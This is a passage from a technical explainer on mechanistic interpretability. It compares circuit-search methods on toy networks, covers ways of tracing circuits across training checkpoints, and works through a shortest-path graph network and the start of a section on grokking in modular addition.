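An invented network small enough to search by hand shows how the methods for cutting a graph differ. It labels each drawing "red circle", "blue circle", "red square" or "blue square". It has four middle nodes, each with one incoming and one outgoing edge. Nodes *p* and *q* both detect colour. Each adds 3 points to the two labels with the right colour and subtracts 3 from the other two. Node *r* does the same for shape with 2 points. Node *s* adds the same amount to all four labels. The label with the most points wins, and the network breaks ties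 at random.

The correct label leads the average label by 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 points. Replacing an edge's value with zero silences the whole route through that node, so the two edges on each route have the same score, which is the lead that is lost:

| Route | Score of each of its two edges |
|---|---|
| Through *p* (colour) | 3 |
| Through *q* (colour) | 3 |
| Through *r* (shape) | 2 |
| Through *s* (neither) | 0 |

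The circuit has to label every drawing correctly with all other edges set to zero.

**Top-*k* selection** keeps the *k* edges with the highest scores. The top two edges carry colour through *p* or *q*, depending on how ties are broken, and the circuit is right half the time because it has no information about shape. The top four include both colour routes but still don't carry shape. The circuit passes only when it includes the top six. The ranking keeps a redundant route because each edge was scored while the duplicate route was also working, and the scores don't show that the two routes carry the same information.

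**Binary search on size** finds the same six edges with fewer tests. The circuit passes with all eight edges, fails with four, passes with six and fails with five, so the search returns six. This saves a lot of time in a large graph, but the search can only choose among circuits given by the ranking. It can also miss a smaller circuit if the test is not monotonic, since a short list of edges may pass when a longer one fails.

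**Greedy removal** removes one edge at a time, starting with the lowest score, and restores the edge if the circuit fails without it. Here it removes both edges through *s* and keeps both edges through *r*. It then removes the edges through *q*, since *p* still supplies the colour, and keeps the edges through *p*, which the circuit now needs. The result has four edges, the fewest possible, because colour and shape each need a route of two edges. The search takes eight tests, one per edge.

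ACDC, a search algorithm that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, works in this way. As Adolfi and colleagues describe it, ACDC removes one component at a time if the effect on behaviour is reasonably small. It runs so quickly that it probably doesn't solve the problems they proved hard, but they regard it as well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits.

The result of greedy removal can also depend on the order in which the search tries parts. In the earlier network with the backup path, trying *P*, *N*, *B1*, *B2* and then *A* leaves only *A*. Trying *A* first, then *P*, *N*, *B1* and *B2*, leaves the other four parts, because once *A* is gone, the backup path is too weak to work without both *P* and *N*. If the search tried parts in different orders at two checkpoints, the circuit could appear to shrink from four parts to one without any change in how the network works.

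Testing one edge at a time is slow in language models, and Senthil Kumar could run ACDC on only 8 of 32 combinations of task and model. His own search removes the lowest-scoring 30% of the remaining edges at once, then scores the rest again. If the circuit fails, the search restores the removed edges and tries a cut half as large, down to 5%. The method normally retrains the model between cuts, but he also ran it with the weights fixed. Those circuits were on average only about a tenth smaller than the ones found by scoring the edges once with integrated gradients, so rescoring does not seem to have helped much in these models.

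**Learned masks** choose which edges to keep all at once, rather than removing them one by one. Each edge gets a number *i* between 0 and 1 and passes on *i* × *z* + (1 − *i*) × *z′*, where *z* is its ordinary value and *z′* is its corrupted value. Training adjusts these numbers, but not the network's weights, to minimise the circuit's error plus a penalty for each edge kept. In the drawing network, dropping the route through *q* reduces the penalty without causing any errors, so the best solution leaves it out.

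Subnetwork probing, which Cao, Sanh and Rush introduced in 2021, learns masks for a network's weights. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues treat the search for edges as a similar optimization problem, and argue that earlier methods relied on inefficient searches or inaccurate approximations. With learned masks, though, two duplicate edges that are each half open can carry as much as one that is fully open, so training also needs a way to push the mask values towards 0 or 1. The circuit's size depends on how heavily training penalizes larger circuits, which someone has to choose. Like other training, learning a mask can also settle on a solution that isn't the best one.

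The performance measure matters for every method that uses scores. If the edges in the drawing network were scored by lost accuracy, those through *p* and *q* would score zero, the same as the useless edges through *s*, because either *p* or *q* can make up for the loss of the other. Using the points lead avoids this problem. However, some backups become active only when the main part fails, and then even a graded measure can make an important edge look useless.

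### Keeping the circuit connected

Taking the top five edges of the drawing network would include only one of the two edges through *r*, and that edge is useless without the other. In large graphs, this kind of selection leaves many such fragments. Hanna and colleagues delete every node that has no incoming edge or no outgoing edge, and repeat until no such nodes are left. When they did this to circuits of 100 and 200 edges that plain attribution patching had found for subject–verb agreement, nothing remained.

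He and colleagues avoid fragments by building the circuit out of complete paths from input to output. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Arrange the nodes so that every edge points forward, and sort the edges from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Take the highest-scoring edge that is not yet in the circuit.
3. Among all the paths from an input to an output that use this edge, find the one whose scores add up to the most, and add the whole path to the circuit.
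4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until *K* paths have been added, or until no edges are left.

A program can carry out step 3 without listing every path. It works forward through the nodes, recording the highest total score of any path that reaches each node. To find this total, it adds each incoming edge's score to the best total at the node where that edge starts, then keeps the largest sum. Working backward in the same way gives the best total from each node to an output. If the chosen edge scores 5, the best path to its start totals 6, and the best path onward from its end totals 3, then the best complete path through the edge totals 14. Finding each path takes time proportional to the number of nodes and edges in the graph.

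In the drawing network, the first path runs through *p* or *q*, the second through the other, and the third through *r*. The circuit passes at *K* = 3 with six edges. It is connected but still contains the duplicate, so a removal pass is worth running afterwards. *K* counts paths, not edges, so one new path may add a single edge or a long chain. Because the scores are never negative, adding them up favours long paths. This makes no difference when all paths have the same length, but in a transformer an edge can skip many layers, so a long chain of weak edges could outscore a short, strong path.

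### Checking the result

A search that tries many circuits on the same inputs may pick one that passes by luck, so the final test needs inputs the search never used. Senthil Kumar used 2,000 examples to rank the edges, another 2,000 to choose the circuit, and 1,000 more for a single final test.

Next, the researcher removes each remaining part, one at a time, to see whether the circuit fails. If the circuit still works without a part, the researcher leaves that part out and starts again, because a part that was needed earlier may have become removable. Hadad and colleagues show that repeating this until nothing can be removed always gives a locally minimal circuit, although the number of tests can grow with the square of the number of parts. In the drawing network, removing any of the four remaining edges reduces the circuit to chance on either colour or shape. However, the circuit of *A*,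 *P* and *N* would also pass this check. Removing parts in pairs would reveal the problem, but a circuit of 400 edges has 79,800 pairs.

Researchers should also compare the circuit with random circuits of the same size. Of the 70 ways to choose four of the drawing network's eight edges, only two pass the test. Of the 28 ways to choose six, 11 pass. So passing is good evidence that the search found something when the circuit has four edges, but much weaker evidence when it has six. The scores can be compared with a random ordering of the edges in a similar way. In Senthil Kumar's experiments on models with unchanged weights, random ordering needed about 13 times as many edges as the integrated-gradients scores to pass the same test, and plain attribution patching needed a little over twice as many.

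In easy cases the choice of score may hardly matter. He and colleagues compared four kinds of score on a network trained to find shortest paths, where theory predicts that the smallest circuit has ten edges. Attribution patching and its integrated-gradients version both found a circuit of that size. So did ranking the edges by the size of their weights, which ignores the task, probably because the L1 penalty used in training had already shrunk most of the other weights. Ranking by how strongly the loss responded to each weight gave a circuit of 12 edges, so the scoring method alone can change the circuit's size by two edges at a single checkpoint.

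## Following the circuit from checkpoint to checkpoint

A search at one checkpoint gives one circuit. To follow a whole training run, researchers have to decide what to keep the same across checkpoints: the parts they test, the standard those parts must meet, or the steps of the algorithm they look for. Each choice produces a different record of the run, and can change when the network appears to have learned the algorithm.

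### Three ways to follow a run

In a fixed-circuit trace, the researcher finds a circuit at one checkpoint, usually the last, and tests the same parts with the weights they had at every other checkpoint. This shows when those parts became sufficient. The trace needs only one search, but it doesn't show whether other parts were sufficient earlier.

In a re-extraction trace, the researcher keeps the standard for sufficiency the same and runs a new search at every checkpoint for the smallest circuit that meets it. This shows the circuit's size and contents at each checkpoint, but not how it works.

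A role trace keeps the steps of the algorithm fixed. The researcher works out the algorithm, usually from the finished network, and then tests at every checkpoint whether any parts carry out each step. Tigges and colleagues did this for indirect object identification in the Pythia models. In the finished models, some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others pass on which name it was and where it appeared, and a last group uses this information to copy the other name. For each step, the team ablated the heads responsible, measured the effect on the logit difference, and divided it by the effect of ablating every part that could influence the same point in the computation. They chose the heads anew at each checkpoint, counting a head only if it scored above 10% on a test of its typical behaviour and ablating it lowered the logit difference.

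The ablation matters because a head's behaviour can be a poor guide to its contribution. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by looking up what came next the first time. Xu identified these heads by the position they attend to, then ablated the ones that lost this pattern during training to see whether they still contributed. Heads that had come to attend mostly to the first position in the text no longer contributed, but those that had come to attend to earlier copies of the current word still did, even though the screen for attention patterns had dropped both groups.

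### One run, three answers

A hypothetical network receives three whole numbers from 0 to 9, *a*, *b* and *c*, and has to output the larger of *a* and *b*, plus *c*. It can take the larger of *a* and *b* and then add *c*, or add *c* to both and then take the larger total. The two methods give the same answer for every input. For 3, 1 and 2, the first gives 3 + 2 and the second gives the larger of 5 and 3, which are both 5.

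The network has two adding nodes, *S1* and *S2*, two comparing nodes, *L1* and *L2*, which pass on the largest number they receive, and an output node, which adds up what it receives. The inputs connect to all of these nodes, the adding nodes connect to the comparing nodes and the output, and the comparing nodes connect to the output, making 23 edges in all. At each checkpoint, the edges in use have a weight of 1 and the others 0. A circuit passes if it is right for all 1,000 possible inputs.

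| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges in use | None | *a* → *S1*, *c* → *S1*, *b* → *S2*, *c* → *S2*, *S1* → *L1*, *S2* → *L1*, *L1* → output | *a* → *L1*, *b* → *L1*, *L1* → output, *c* → output | *a* → *L2*, *b* → *L2*, *L2* → output, *c* → output |
| Full network's accuracy | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed-circuit trace: accuracy of the final circuit | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 100% |
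| Re-extraction trace: smallest sufficient circuit | None | 7 edges | 4 edges | 4 edges |
| Role trace: larger number first, then add *c* | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |

The role test runs the network on 3, 1 and 2 but gives one node the value it has when the inputs are 2, 6 and 4. If that node carries the larger of *a* and *b*, its new value is 6 and the output becomes 6 + 2 = 8. This happens with *L1* at checkpoint 3 and with *L2* at checkpoint 4. At checkpoint 2, *L1* carries a total that already includes *c*, so its new value is 10 and the output becomes 10. Replacing the value of *S1* or *S2* gives 6 or 10, so no node passes at this checkpoint.

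The fixed-circuit trace makes it look as if nothing worked until checkpoint 4. The re-extraction trace shows a working circuit at checkpoint 2 and a smaller one at checkpoint 3, but the circuit sizes don't show that the method changed between those checkpoints. The role trace shows the larger-first method at checkpoint 3.

### Five dates

A researcher who runs all three traces can read off five dates:

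| Date | First checkpoint at which | In the invented run |
|---|---|---|
| The task is performed | The full network meets a set standard on unseen inputs | 2 |
| A small circuit suffices | Some sufficient circuit is much smaller than the network (here, under a third of the edges) | 2 |
| The role tests pass | Some parts carry out every step of the algorithm | 3 |
| The size stops falling | The smallest sufficient circuit has reached its lasting size | 3 |
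| The final circuit suffices | The parts that make up the last circuit can do the task alone | 4 |

The order can differ in other runs. For example, a small circuit may suffice before the network performs the task. In practice, circuit size fluctuates, so we also need a rule for deciding when it stops falling. In one of Yao and colleagues' models, the size fell to 21 neurons and later rose to 41. One workable rule is to take the first checkpoint from which the size stays within a set margin of its final value.

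The last two dates in the table depend on when training ends, so nobody can know them during training. If the invented run had stopped at checkpoint 3, the final circuit would have been the one through *L1*, and it would have sufficed from checkpoint 3. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about progress measures, which are numbers that track how far a mechanism has formed. Researchers typically derive these measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints, so they have used them to explain past changes much more often than to predict new ones. A re-extraction trace doesn't require the finished network, so researchers can run one during training.

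### When is the algorithm implemented?

The easiest date to find is when the network first performs the task, but a good score doesn't show which method the network is using. For example, He and colleagues trained a network both to find shortest paths and to tell which points of a graph can be reached. It judged reachability correctly on every test case, but by checking its own shortest-path distance instead of running the separate search they were trying to teach it.

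The date when the final circuit first suffices depends on where the computation is. Between checkpoints 3 and 4, the invented network moved a computation from *L1* to *L2* and changed nothing else, so it didn't learn a new one. The date is still useful to someone who wants to monitor or disable those particular parts. The date when the circuit stops shrinking marks the end of a clean-up, which must come after the network has learned the computation. That leaves the first small circuit and the role tests as ways to date the learning itself.

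One view is that a redundant implementation, which spreads the work over more parts than it needs, still counts as an implementation. A program with unnecessary lines still runs its algorithm, and deleting them only makes it shorter. He and colleagues interpret their shortest-path network this way. The network had a sufficient circuit about 2,000 passes through the training data before the final circuit worked alone, and they describe the later pruning as refining a model that already generalized. They also found that the extra edges in the early circuit were necessary at that stage, not left over from memorizing the training data.

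On a stricter view, an algorithm is a sequence of steps, so to claim that a network implements one, we have to identify the parts that carry out each step. Checkpoint 2 supports this view because its circuit is small and always right, but adds before it compares. Dating the larger-first method from the first small circuit would therefore place it one checkpoint too early. Testing more inputs wouldn't reveal the error, since the two methods always give the same answer.

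Role tests are limited too, because they detect only the steps the researcher thought of. The network failed them at checkpoint 2 because it was using a different algorithm. Results can also be a matter of degree. Tigges and colleagues' scores are percentages, so someone has to decide how high a score counts as carrying out a step.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. Suppose checkpoint 3 had used both comparing nodes, with each supplying half of the larger number. Its circuit would have had seven edges, as many as the one at checkpoint 2, but it would still have taken the larger number first and then added *c*. A network with extra parts can still implement an algorithm, provided it follows the algorithm's steps.

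The best date for a named algorithm is therefore the first checkpoint where its role tests pass on parts that together form a sufficient circuit of any size. In the invented run, this is checkpoint 3. When nobody has worked out the algorithm's steps, the first small sufficient circuit supports only the weaker claim that the network had some compact method by that checkpoint.

### Measuring how much two circuits share

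A re-extraction trace produces a list of parts for each checkpoint. Researchers compare two such lists, *A* and *B*, with one of two measures:

Jaccard similarity = parts in both *A* and *B* ÷ parts in at least one of them

containment = parts in both *A* and *B* ÷ parts in the smaller of the two

In Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues found a circuit of 42 neurons at step 8,000 and one of 21 at step 18,000. All 21 were in the earlier circuit, so the two circuits have a Jaccard similarity of 21 ÷ 42 = 0.5 and a containment of 21 ÷ 21 = 1. When one circuit lies inside another, Jaccard similarity is the smaller size divided by the larger, so it drops when a circuit loses parts, even if it gains none.

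Two circuits of 30 neurons that share 20 also have a Jaccard similarity of 0.5, since 40 neurons appear in at least one of them. But their containment is only 0.67, because a third of the neurons were replaced. Jaccard similarity alone can't distinguish this change from a circuit losing half its neurons.

A growing circuit causes the same confusion. Xu compared the first induction heads to form with those present at the end of training and found a Jaccard similarity of 0.33 in both Pythia-1b and OLMo-1B, another language model with public checkpoints. OLMo-1B had only gained heads, so containment would be 1, while Pythia-1b had also lost some.

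Containment has the opposite weakness, because a single neuron scores 1 against any circuit that includes it, even one with a thousand neurons. Researchers should therefore report both measures, along with the sizes of the two circuits.

Neither measure can show whether the method changed. In the invented run, the network changed its method between checkpoints 2 and 3. The circuits at those checkpoints share one of their ten distinct edges, so Jaccard similarity is 0.10 and containment is 0.25. The method stayed the same between checkpoints 3 and 4, but those circuits share one of seven distinct edges, which gives a similar Jaccard score of 0.14 and the same containment.

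Some overlap also arises by chance. If the larger of two circuits contains 600 of a graph's 1,000 edges, about 60% of the edges in a random smaller circuit will also be in the larger one. Senthil Kumar therefore divides the observed Jaccard similarity by the value expected for random circuits of the same sizes. He ran his method repeatedly with different random seeds and compared the resulting circuits for indirect object identification. The typical Jaccard similarity was only 0.53, but this was 205 times the chance value. Containment was 0.93, so the circuits differed mainly in size.

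The search itself can also change which edges a circuit includes. Méloux and colleagues ran 330 searches on GPT-2 small with various settings, keeping the task and the network's weights the same. The searches selected 464 different edges at least once, but only 7 appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. Before treating a difference between checkpoints as a change in the network, researchers should repeat the search at a single checkpoint to see how much its results vary.

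### Choosing checkpoints, thresholds and training runs

Networks do much of their learning on simple tasks early in training, so the early checkpoints need to be close together. Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints, taken at step 0, at steps that double from 1 to 512, and then at every thousandth step up to 143,000. Even this spacing can be too coarse. Yao and colleagues followed ten training runs of Pythia-410m. At step 512, all ten got less than 2% of the agreement pairs right. By step 2,000 the median was about 97%, and the only public checkpoint in between is at step 1,000.

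Events that fall between the same two checkpoints look simultaneous. Xu used about ten checkpoints per model, with none for Pythia-1b between roughly 1 billion and 6 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of training text. Induction heads and heads that attend mostly to the first position both appeared at the 6-billion checkpoint, but Xu considers the checkpoints too far apart to show whether they formed together. The earliest public checkpoint for OLMoE, a related model, is at 20 billion tokens and already contains induction heads, so they formed sometime earlier, but it is unknown when.

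Researchers should date a change as an interval, such as "between steps 1,000 and 2,000". They can first test widely spaced checkpoints, then test every available checkpoint around each change. Those who train their own networks can save extra checkpoints around the point where the score starts to rise.

A constant threshold has to mean the same thing throughout training. Xu counts a head as an induction head if it attends to the right position at least 50 times as much as to a typical other position. To see what ratios arise by chance, Xu calculated them for randomly chosen positions at five checkpoints of Pythia-1b. The 99th percentile of these ratios stayed between 1.45 and 2.08, so 50 was far above ordinary noise at all five checkpoints. The highest ratio varied much more, from about 7 to 768, so it would be a poor basis for a threshold.

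The search should also use the same spacing between circuit sizes at every checkpoint. To save time, Yao and colleagues tested only powers of two and estimated the values in between. A drop from 42 neurons to 21 is therefore much stronger evidence of shrinkage than a drop from 15 to 14.

A single training run may also be unusual. Yao and colleagues compared the circuits at step 50,000 and at the end of training in each of the ten Pythia-410m runs. In eight runs, more than 90% of the smaller circuit's neurons were also in the larger one. In the other two, the loss had spiked between those steps, and the overlap was 0 of 12 neurons in one run and 1 of 35 in the other. A researcher with only one run could have concluded either that circuits keep their neurons or that they replace nearly all of them. Researchers have to compare runs by dates, sizes and roles, because neurons with the same number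 in different runs have no particular connection.

Circuits found before the network can do the task mean little, so it is best to leave those checkpoints blank. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* leaves necessity blank wherever the full model's accuracy is zero or the circuit is empty. A zero there would suggest that the model could do the task without the circuit. Tigges and colleagues similarly ran their role tests only after every type of head they were looking for had appeared in the circuit.

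A fixed-circuit trace with an absolute threshold can still start at step 0, because the final circuit may work on its own before the full network works.

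## A worked case: a graph network that learns shortest paths

Researchers seldom know in advance how small a circuit should be, but for the shortest-path network that He and colleagues studied, a theorem gives the size of the smallest circuit that could do the task. The network is also small enough for a person to read the weights in the final circuit and work out what each one does.

### The algorithm and the network

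The input is a map of points connected by links, and each link has a length. Computer scientists call such a map a graph, its points nodes and its links edges, but here "node" and "edge" refer only to parts of the neural network. One point is the source, and the task is to find the length of the shortest route from the source to each other point.

The Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method from the 1950s, does this by repeated updates. At the start, the source has a distance of 0 and every other point has a placeholder larger than any route, such as 1,000. In each step, every point *v* gets a new distance:

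new distance of *v* = smallest value of (distance of *u* + length of the link from *u* to *v*)

Here *u* stands for each neighbour of *v* in turn, and also for *v* itself, which has a link of length 0 to itself. With this self-loop, *v* keeps its current distance when no route through a neighbour is shorter.

Take three points, *s*, *a* and *b*, with *s* as the source. The link between *s* and *a* has length 2, the one between *a* and *b* has length 3, and the one between *s* and *b* has length 7.

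| | *s* | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After step 1 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| After step 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

In the first step, *b* gets 0 + 7 = 7 from the direct link. In the second, the route through *a* gives 2 + 3 = 5, which is shorter. After two steps, every distance below 1,000 is the length of the shortest route with at most two links.

He and colleagues trained a graph neural network, a type of network that stores some numbers for each point and updates them using the numbers stored for neighbouring points. Its two layers correspond to two steps of the algorithm. Each layer works as follows:

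1. An aggregation block, which is a small network in its own right, receives a neighbour's numbers and the length of the link to that neighbour. It runs once for each neighbour and once for the point itself.
2. The layer takes the minimum of the results.
3. An update block, also a small network, combines this minimum with the point's own numbers to produce its new numbers.

The minimum operation is built into the network, so training only has to find weights that add a distance to a length and pass on the result. All points share these weights, so a network trained on tiny maps can run on large ones. The network has 18,240 edges, one for each weight between two neurons.

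The training maps follow the design in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They have at most six points, and nearly all are simple chains. The test set has hundreds of maps with up to 200 points. Some are small loops, some link every pair of points, and some link about half of the pairs, chosen at random. Stored training answers would not help the network on these maps.

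Training lasted 20,000 epochs, or passes through the training maps. It minimised the mean squared error plus an L1 penalty of strength 0.001, with a little weight decay.

### Why the smallest circuit has ten edges

Nerem and colleagues analysed a similar loss, the average error plus a fixed penalty for each non-zero weight. They proved that a network whose loss is close enough to the minimum on a suitable set of small maps must carry out Bellman–Ford on maps of any size, with at most a small proportional error. In part of the proof, they count the non-zero weights the network needs.

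The output of each update block has to depend on its input. Otherwise, on a map with two points and one link of length 1, the network would give both points the same distance, when the right answers are 0 and 1. This requires at least one non-zero weight in each of the block's two stages, so the two update blocks need at least four non-zero weights in total.

The aggregation blocks need more, because each has to use both the neighbour's distance and the length of the link. The proof shows this with a map of six points in two rows, *v0*, *v1*, *v2* and *u0*, *u1*, *u2*. Links along a row have length 0, and diagonal links from each point to the next point in the other row have length 1. If *v0* is the source, *v2* is at distance 0 and *u2* is at distance 1. But *v2* and *u2* have the same two neighbours, *v1* and *u1*, and each has one link of length 0 and one of length 1. A second layer that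 ignored either the distances or the lengths would therefore give *v2* and *u2* the same answer. A first layer that ignored either would give *v1* and *u1* the same value, so the second layer could not distinguish *v2* from *u2*.

Each aggregation block therefore needs two non-zero weights in its first stage, one for the distance and one for the length, and at least one in its second. That makes at least six for the two blocks and at least ten in total. The general formula for the minimum is *mL* + *mK* + *K*, where *m* is the number of stages in each block, *L* the number of layers and *K* the number of steps of the algorithm, all of which are 2 here.

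Ten weights are also enough. In each layer, two edges bring the distance and the length to one neuron, which adds them. A third edge passes on the sum, and after the layer takes the minimum, two more carry that minimum through the update block. The weights don't all have to be 1. The first layer can store half of each distance if the second layer doubles it before adding the next length. In the three-point map, the first layer would store 1 for *a* and 3.5 for *b*, and the second would compute 2 × 1 + 3 = 5 for the route to *b* through *a*.

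This lower limit holds at every checkpoint, because the counting argument doesn't depend on how the network was trained. A circuit is itself a network of this kind, with every weight outside the circuit set to zero, so no circuit with fewer than ten edges can get both small maps right. A ten-edge circuit that gets both right is therefore cardinally minimal, a property that is usually very hard to prove.

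The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a circuit. Ordinary training can't directly minimize the number of non-zero weights, because that number changes in jumps and has no slope to follow, so both teams used an L1 penalty as a substitute. In a two-layer experiment by Nerem and colleagues, the test error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it, and only the network trained with the penalty came close to the sparse solution. In a one-layer version, both networks had a training error of about 0.002, so training error alone would not have shown which one had learned the algorithm. The test error was 0.00008 with the penalty and 0.212 without it.

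### From 73 edges to ten

To score the edges, He and colleagues paired each map with a corrupted copy in which every link had length 0, the source started at 1,000 and all other points started at 0. They ran each circuit as a network of its own, without the other weights. Their test loss is based on the ratio of the true distance to the predicted one:

error at a point = |1 − true distance ÷ predicted distance|

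Predicting 5.1 for *b* instead of 5 gives an error of about 0.02. The loss adds up the errors for all points within two links of the source, then averages these totals over the test maps.

| Epoch | Sufficient circuit found | Its test loss | Do the final ten edges work alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73 edges | 0.0578 | No |
| 2,000 | 31 edges | 0.0565 | No |
| 3,000 | 10 edges | 0.0545 (at the end of training) | Yes, from about this epoch |

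The full network did well on the large test maps by about epoch 1,000, almost as soon as it had fitted the training maps, so this is not grokking in the usual sense. A fixed-circuit trace, which follows only the final ten edges, would date the learning to epoch 3,000, but the re-extraction trace shows that 0.4% of the network's edges could already do the task at epoch 1,000.

The final circuit did slightly better than the full network, whose test loss at the end of training was 0.0578. It was also necessary, since removing it raised the loss to about 21,871, and the rest of the network couldn't do the task. The exact size of that loss means little, because the formula divides by the predicted distance and gives enormous errors when the prediction is close to zero.

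He and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting weights. The final circuits used different neurons but did the same computation, and the final edges again generalized later than the full network. The delay was therefore not unique to one run, although the counts of 73 and 31 edges come from a single run.

This network is unusually easy to study. The same team trained a denser network, with 99,712 edges, on seven graph algorithms at once, and no theorem gives the size of its smallest circuits. Ranking edges by the size of their weights was enough to find the ten-edge circuit in the first network, but in the denser one it did worse than the other scoring methods on most of the seven tasks.

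### Whether the early circuit needed its extra edges

He and his colleagues think the extra edges in the early circuit are necessary, not left over from memorizing. The 73-edge circuit works on large maps that the network never saw in training, so it can't consist mainly of stored answers.

But their evidence doesn't show that every extra edge was needed. At epoch 1,000, the final ten edges failed on their own, so a working circuit needed others too. At least 63 of the 73 edges were outside the final ten, and adding a few of them might have been enough. The search could easily have included useless edges, because it adds whole paths, each up to eight edges long. The smallest working circuit at that checkpoint therefore had at most 73 edges and, by the theorem, at least ten.

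A removal pass would narrow this gap. Researchers could also disable only the extra edges in the full network at epoch 1,000 to test whether the network relied on them when everything else was working, which is a separate question from whether the circuit needed them.

It would also help to know how the ten edges failed. Suppose two equal routes led to the output at epoch 1,000, and the final circuit included only one of them. That route would give half of every distance, such as 2.5 instead of 5 for *b*. The error would be |1 − 5 ÷ 2.5| = 1 at every point other than the source, which is a clear failure. Yet the ten edges would already be adding and comparing distances correctly, and doubling the last weight would fix the output. The extra edges would then have been necessary for the right scale but not for any step of the algorithm.

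The corrupted inputs were altered copies of the test maps, so the search and the final test seem to have used the same maps. This overlap matters little for the ten-edge circuit, since its weights are readable and its size matches the theorem. The two larger circuits lack this support, so testing them on new maps would be worthwhile.

The theorem also doesn't show that the network was using Bellman–Ford at epoch 1,000, because it applies only to networks close to the lowest possible loss, and those have exactly ten non-zero weights. The good results on large maps make Bellman–Ford likely, and a role test could check it directly. In the three-point map, a researcher could replace the numbers stored for *a* after the first layer with those from a map where *a* is at distance 1. If the second layer adds the length of the link to this distance, the answer for *b* should change from 5 to 1 + 3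 = 4.

### A network that has to learn the minimum

In an earlier version of the experiment, the maps had no self-loops, so each layer took the minimum over only a point's neighbours. A point could then lose a distance that was already the shortest. In the three-point map, the first step would replace the source's 0 with 1,000 + 2 = 1,002. To prevent this, the update block had to learn to compare the best value from the neighbours, *n*, with the point's own value, *p*.

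It could do so because its neurons apply a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. This is enough to compute a minimum:

min(*n*, *p*) = *n* − ReLU(*n* − *p*)

If *n* is larger than *p*, the ReLU leaves *n* − *p* unchanged, and *n* − (*n* − *p*) = *p*. Otherwise the ReLU gives zero, and the result is *n*. For *n* = 10 and *p* = 4, this gives 10 − 6 = 4. For *n* = 4 and *p* = 10, it gives 4 − 0 = 4.

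He and colleagues found an approximate version of this formula in the trained weights. One neuron computes ReLU(0.5905*n* − 0.6102*p*), and the next edge multiplies the result by 0.9620. When *n* is clearly larger than *p*, this gives 0.5681*n* − 0.5870*p*, which is almost proportional to *n* − *p*. A later part of the network can rescale this correction and subtract it from *n*. For *n* = 10 and *p* = 4, the correction is 3.33. Dividing it by 0.5681, so that *n* cancels exactly, gives 5.87, and subtracting that from 10 gives a minimum of 4.13 instead of 4.

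This network also generalized early, but its circuit took much longer to reach its final form. The search found a sufficient circuit of 20 edges at epoch 10,000 and one of 17 edges at the end of training. The final 17 edges weren't sufficient on their own until around epoch 18,000. If training had stopped at epoch 15,000, a fixed-circuit trace would probably have followed a slightly larger circuit and given an earlier date for when the circuit became sufficient.

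The evidence that the extra edges were useful is better here, because we know which edges disappeared and what they did. They ran to and from a single neuron in the first update block, and an inspection of the weights showed that this neuron helped compute the minimum. So the network seems to have kept computing the same minimum with fewer parts. It is unclear whether 17 edges is the fewest possible. The theorem's figure of ten assumes self-loops, so it doesn't give the size of the smallest circuit for a network that also has to learn the minimum.

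### A shortcut behind a perfect score

He and colleagues also trained a network that predicted reachability perfectly by using its own shortest-path distances. A point counted as reachable if it was within two links of the source. The team had meant the network to learn breadth-first search, which marks the source and then, in each step, marks every neighbour of a marked point. The network had an extra input for the starting marks and an extra output for its answer.

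The circuit had 11 of the network's 18,432 edges and was almost identical to the Bellman–Ford circuit. The weights showed how the network decided whether a point was reachable:

reachability score = 2.6463 − 0.2927 × *h*

Here *h* is the value of the neuron that holds the network's own shortest-path distance, on an internal scale. A positive score means "reachable", so the network counts a point as reachable when *h* is below about 9.04. This works because unreachable points keep their placeholder of 1,000, which gives them a much higher *h*.

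Breadth-first search ignores the lengths of links, so the two methods should disagree about a point at the end of a very long link. The network gave the right answer for points with the placeholder, so its cut-off must correspond to a distance below 1,000. It would wrongly classify a reachable point beyond that distance as unreachable. The test maps evidently contained no such points, even though the team had added tree-shaped maps to include more unreachable points. More maps of the same kind would not have exposed the shortcut, but maps with much longer links should expose it.

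Four more runs from different starting weights produced circuits that worked the same way. In the main run, removing the circuit reduced accuracy on reachability to 81.98%, the score for calling every point reachable. The circuit alone scored 98.31%, so it accounts for about nine-tenths of the full network's improvement over that baseline. Weights outside the circuit must supply the rest, and they might perform some real breadth-first search. Researchers could test this by changing the starting marks but not the distances, then checking whether any of the full network's answers about reachability change.

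## Arithmetic and parity: circuits before and after delayed generalization

The shortest-path network did well on unseen maps almost as soon as it had fitted its training maps. In grokking, thousands of passes through the data separate those two events, so researchers can examine the network in between. Three papers from 2023 did this for addition and parity. Much of the field's thinking about grokking still builds on them, though later research has qualified all three.

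### Adding on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. The model receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and has to output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so the answer for 100 and 50 is 37. It had four attention heads and 512 neurons in its MLP block, and it was trained with strong weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon fitted these pairs, but its accuracy on the others stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it climbed to nearly 100%.

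The finished network treats each number as a position on a circle with 113 equally spaced positions. Adding a number means moving further round the circle, and anything beyond a full turn starts again from zero, which gives the remainder. The network uses several circles at once, each with its own frequency *k*. On the circle with frequency *k*, the number *n* sits at position *k* × *n*, again modulo 113, so its angle is:

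angle of *n* = 2π × *k* × *n* ÷ 113

In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely, the key frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle with frequency 14, the number 100 is at position 44, because 14 × 100 = 1,400, which leaves a remainder of 44 when divided by 113. The number 50 is at position 22. The two positions add up to 66, which is also the position of the right answer, 37.

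The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. For every key frequency, it works as follows:

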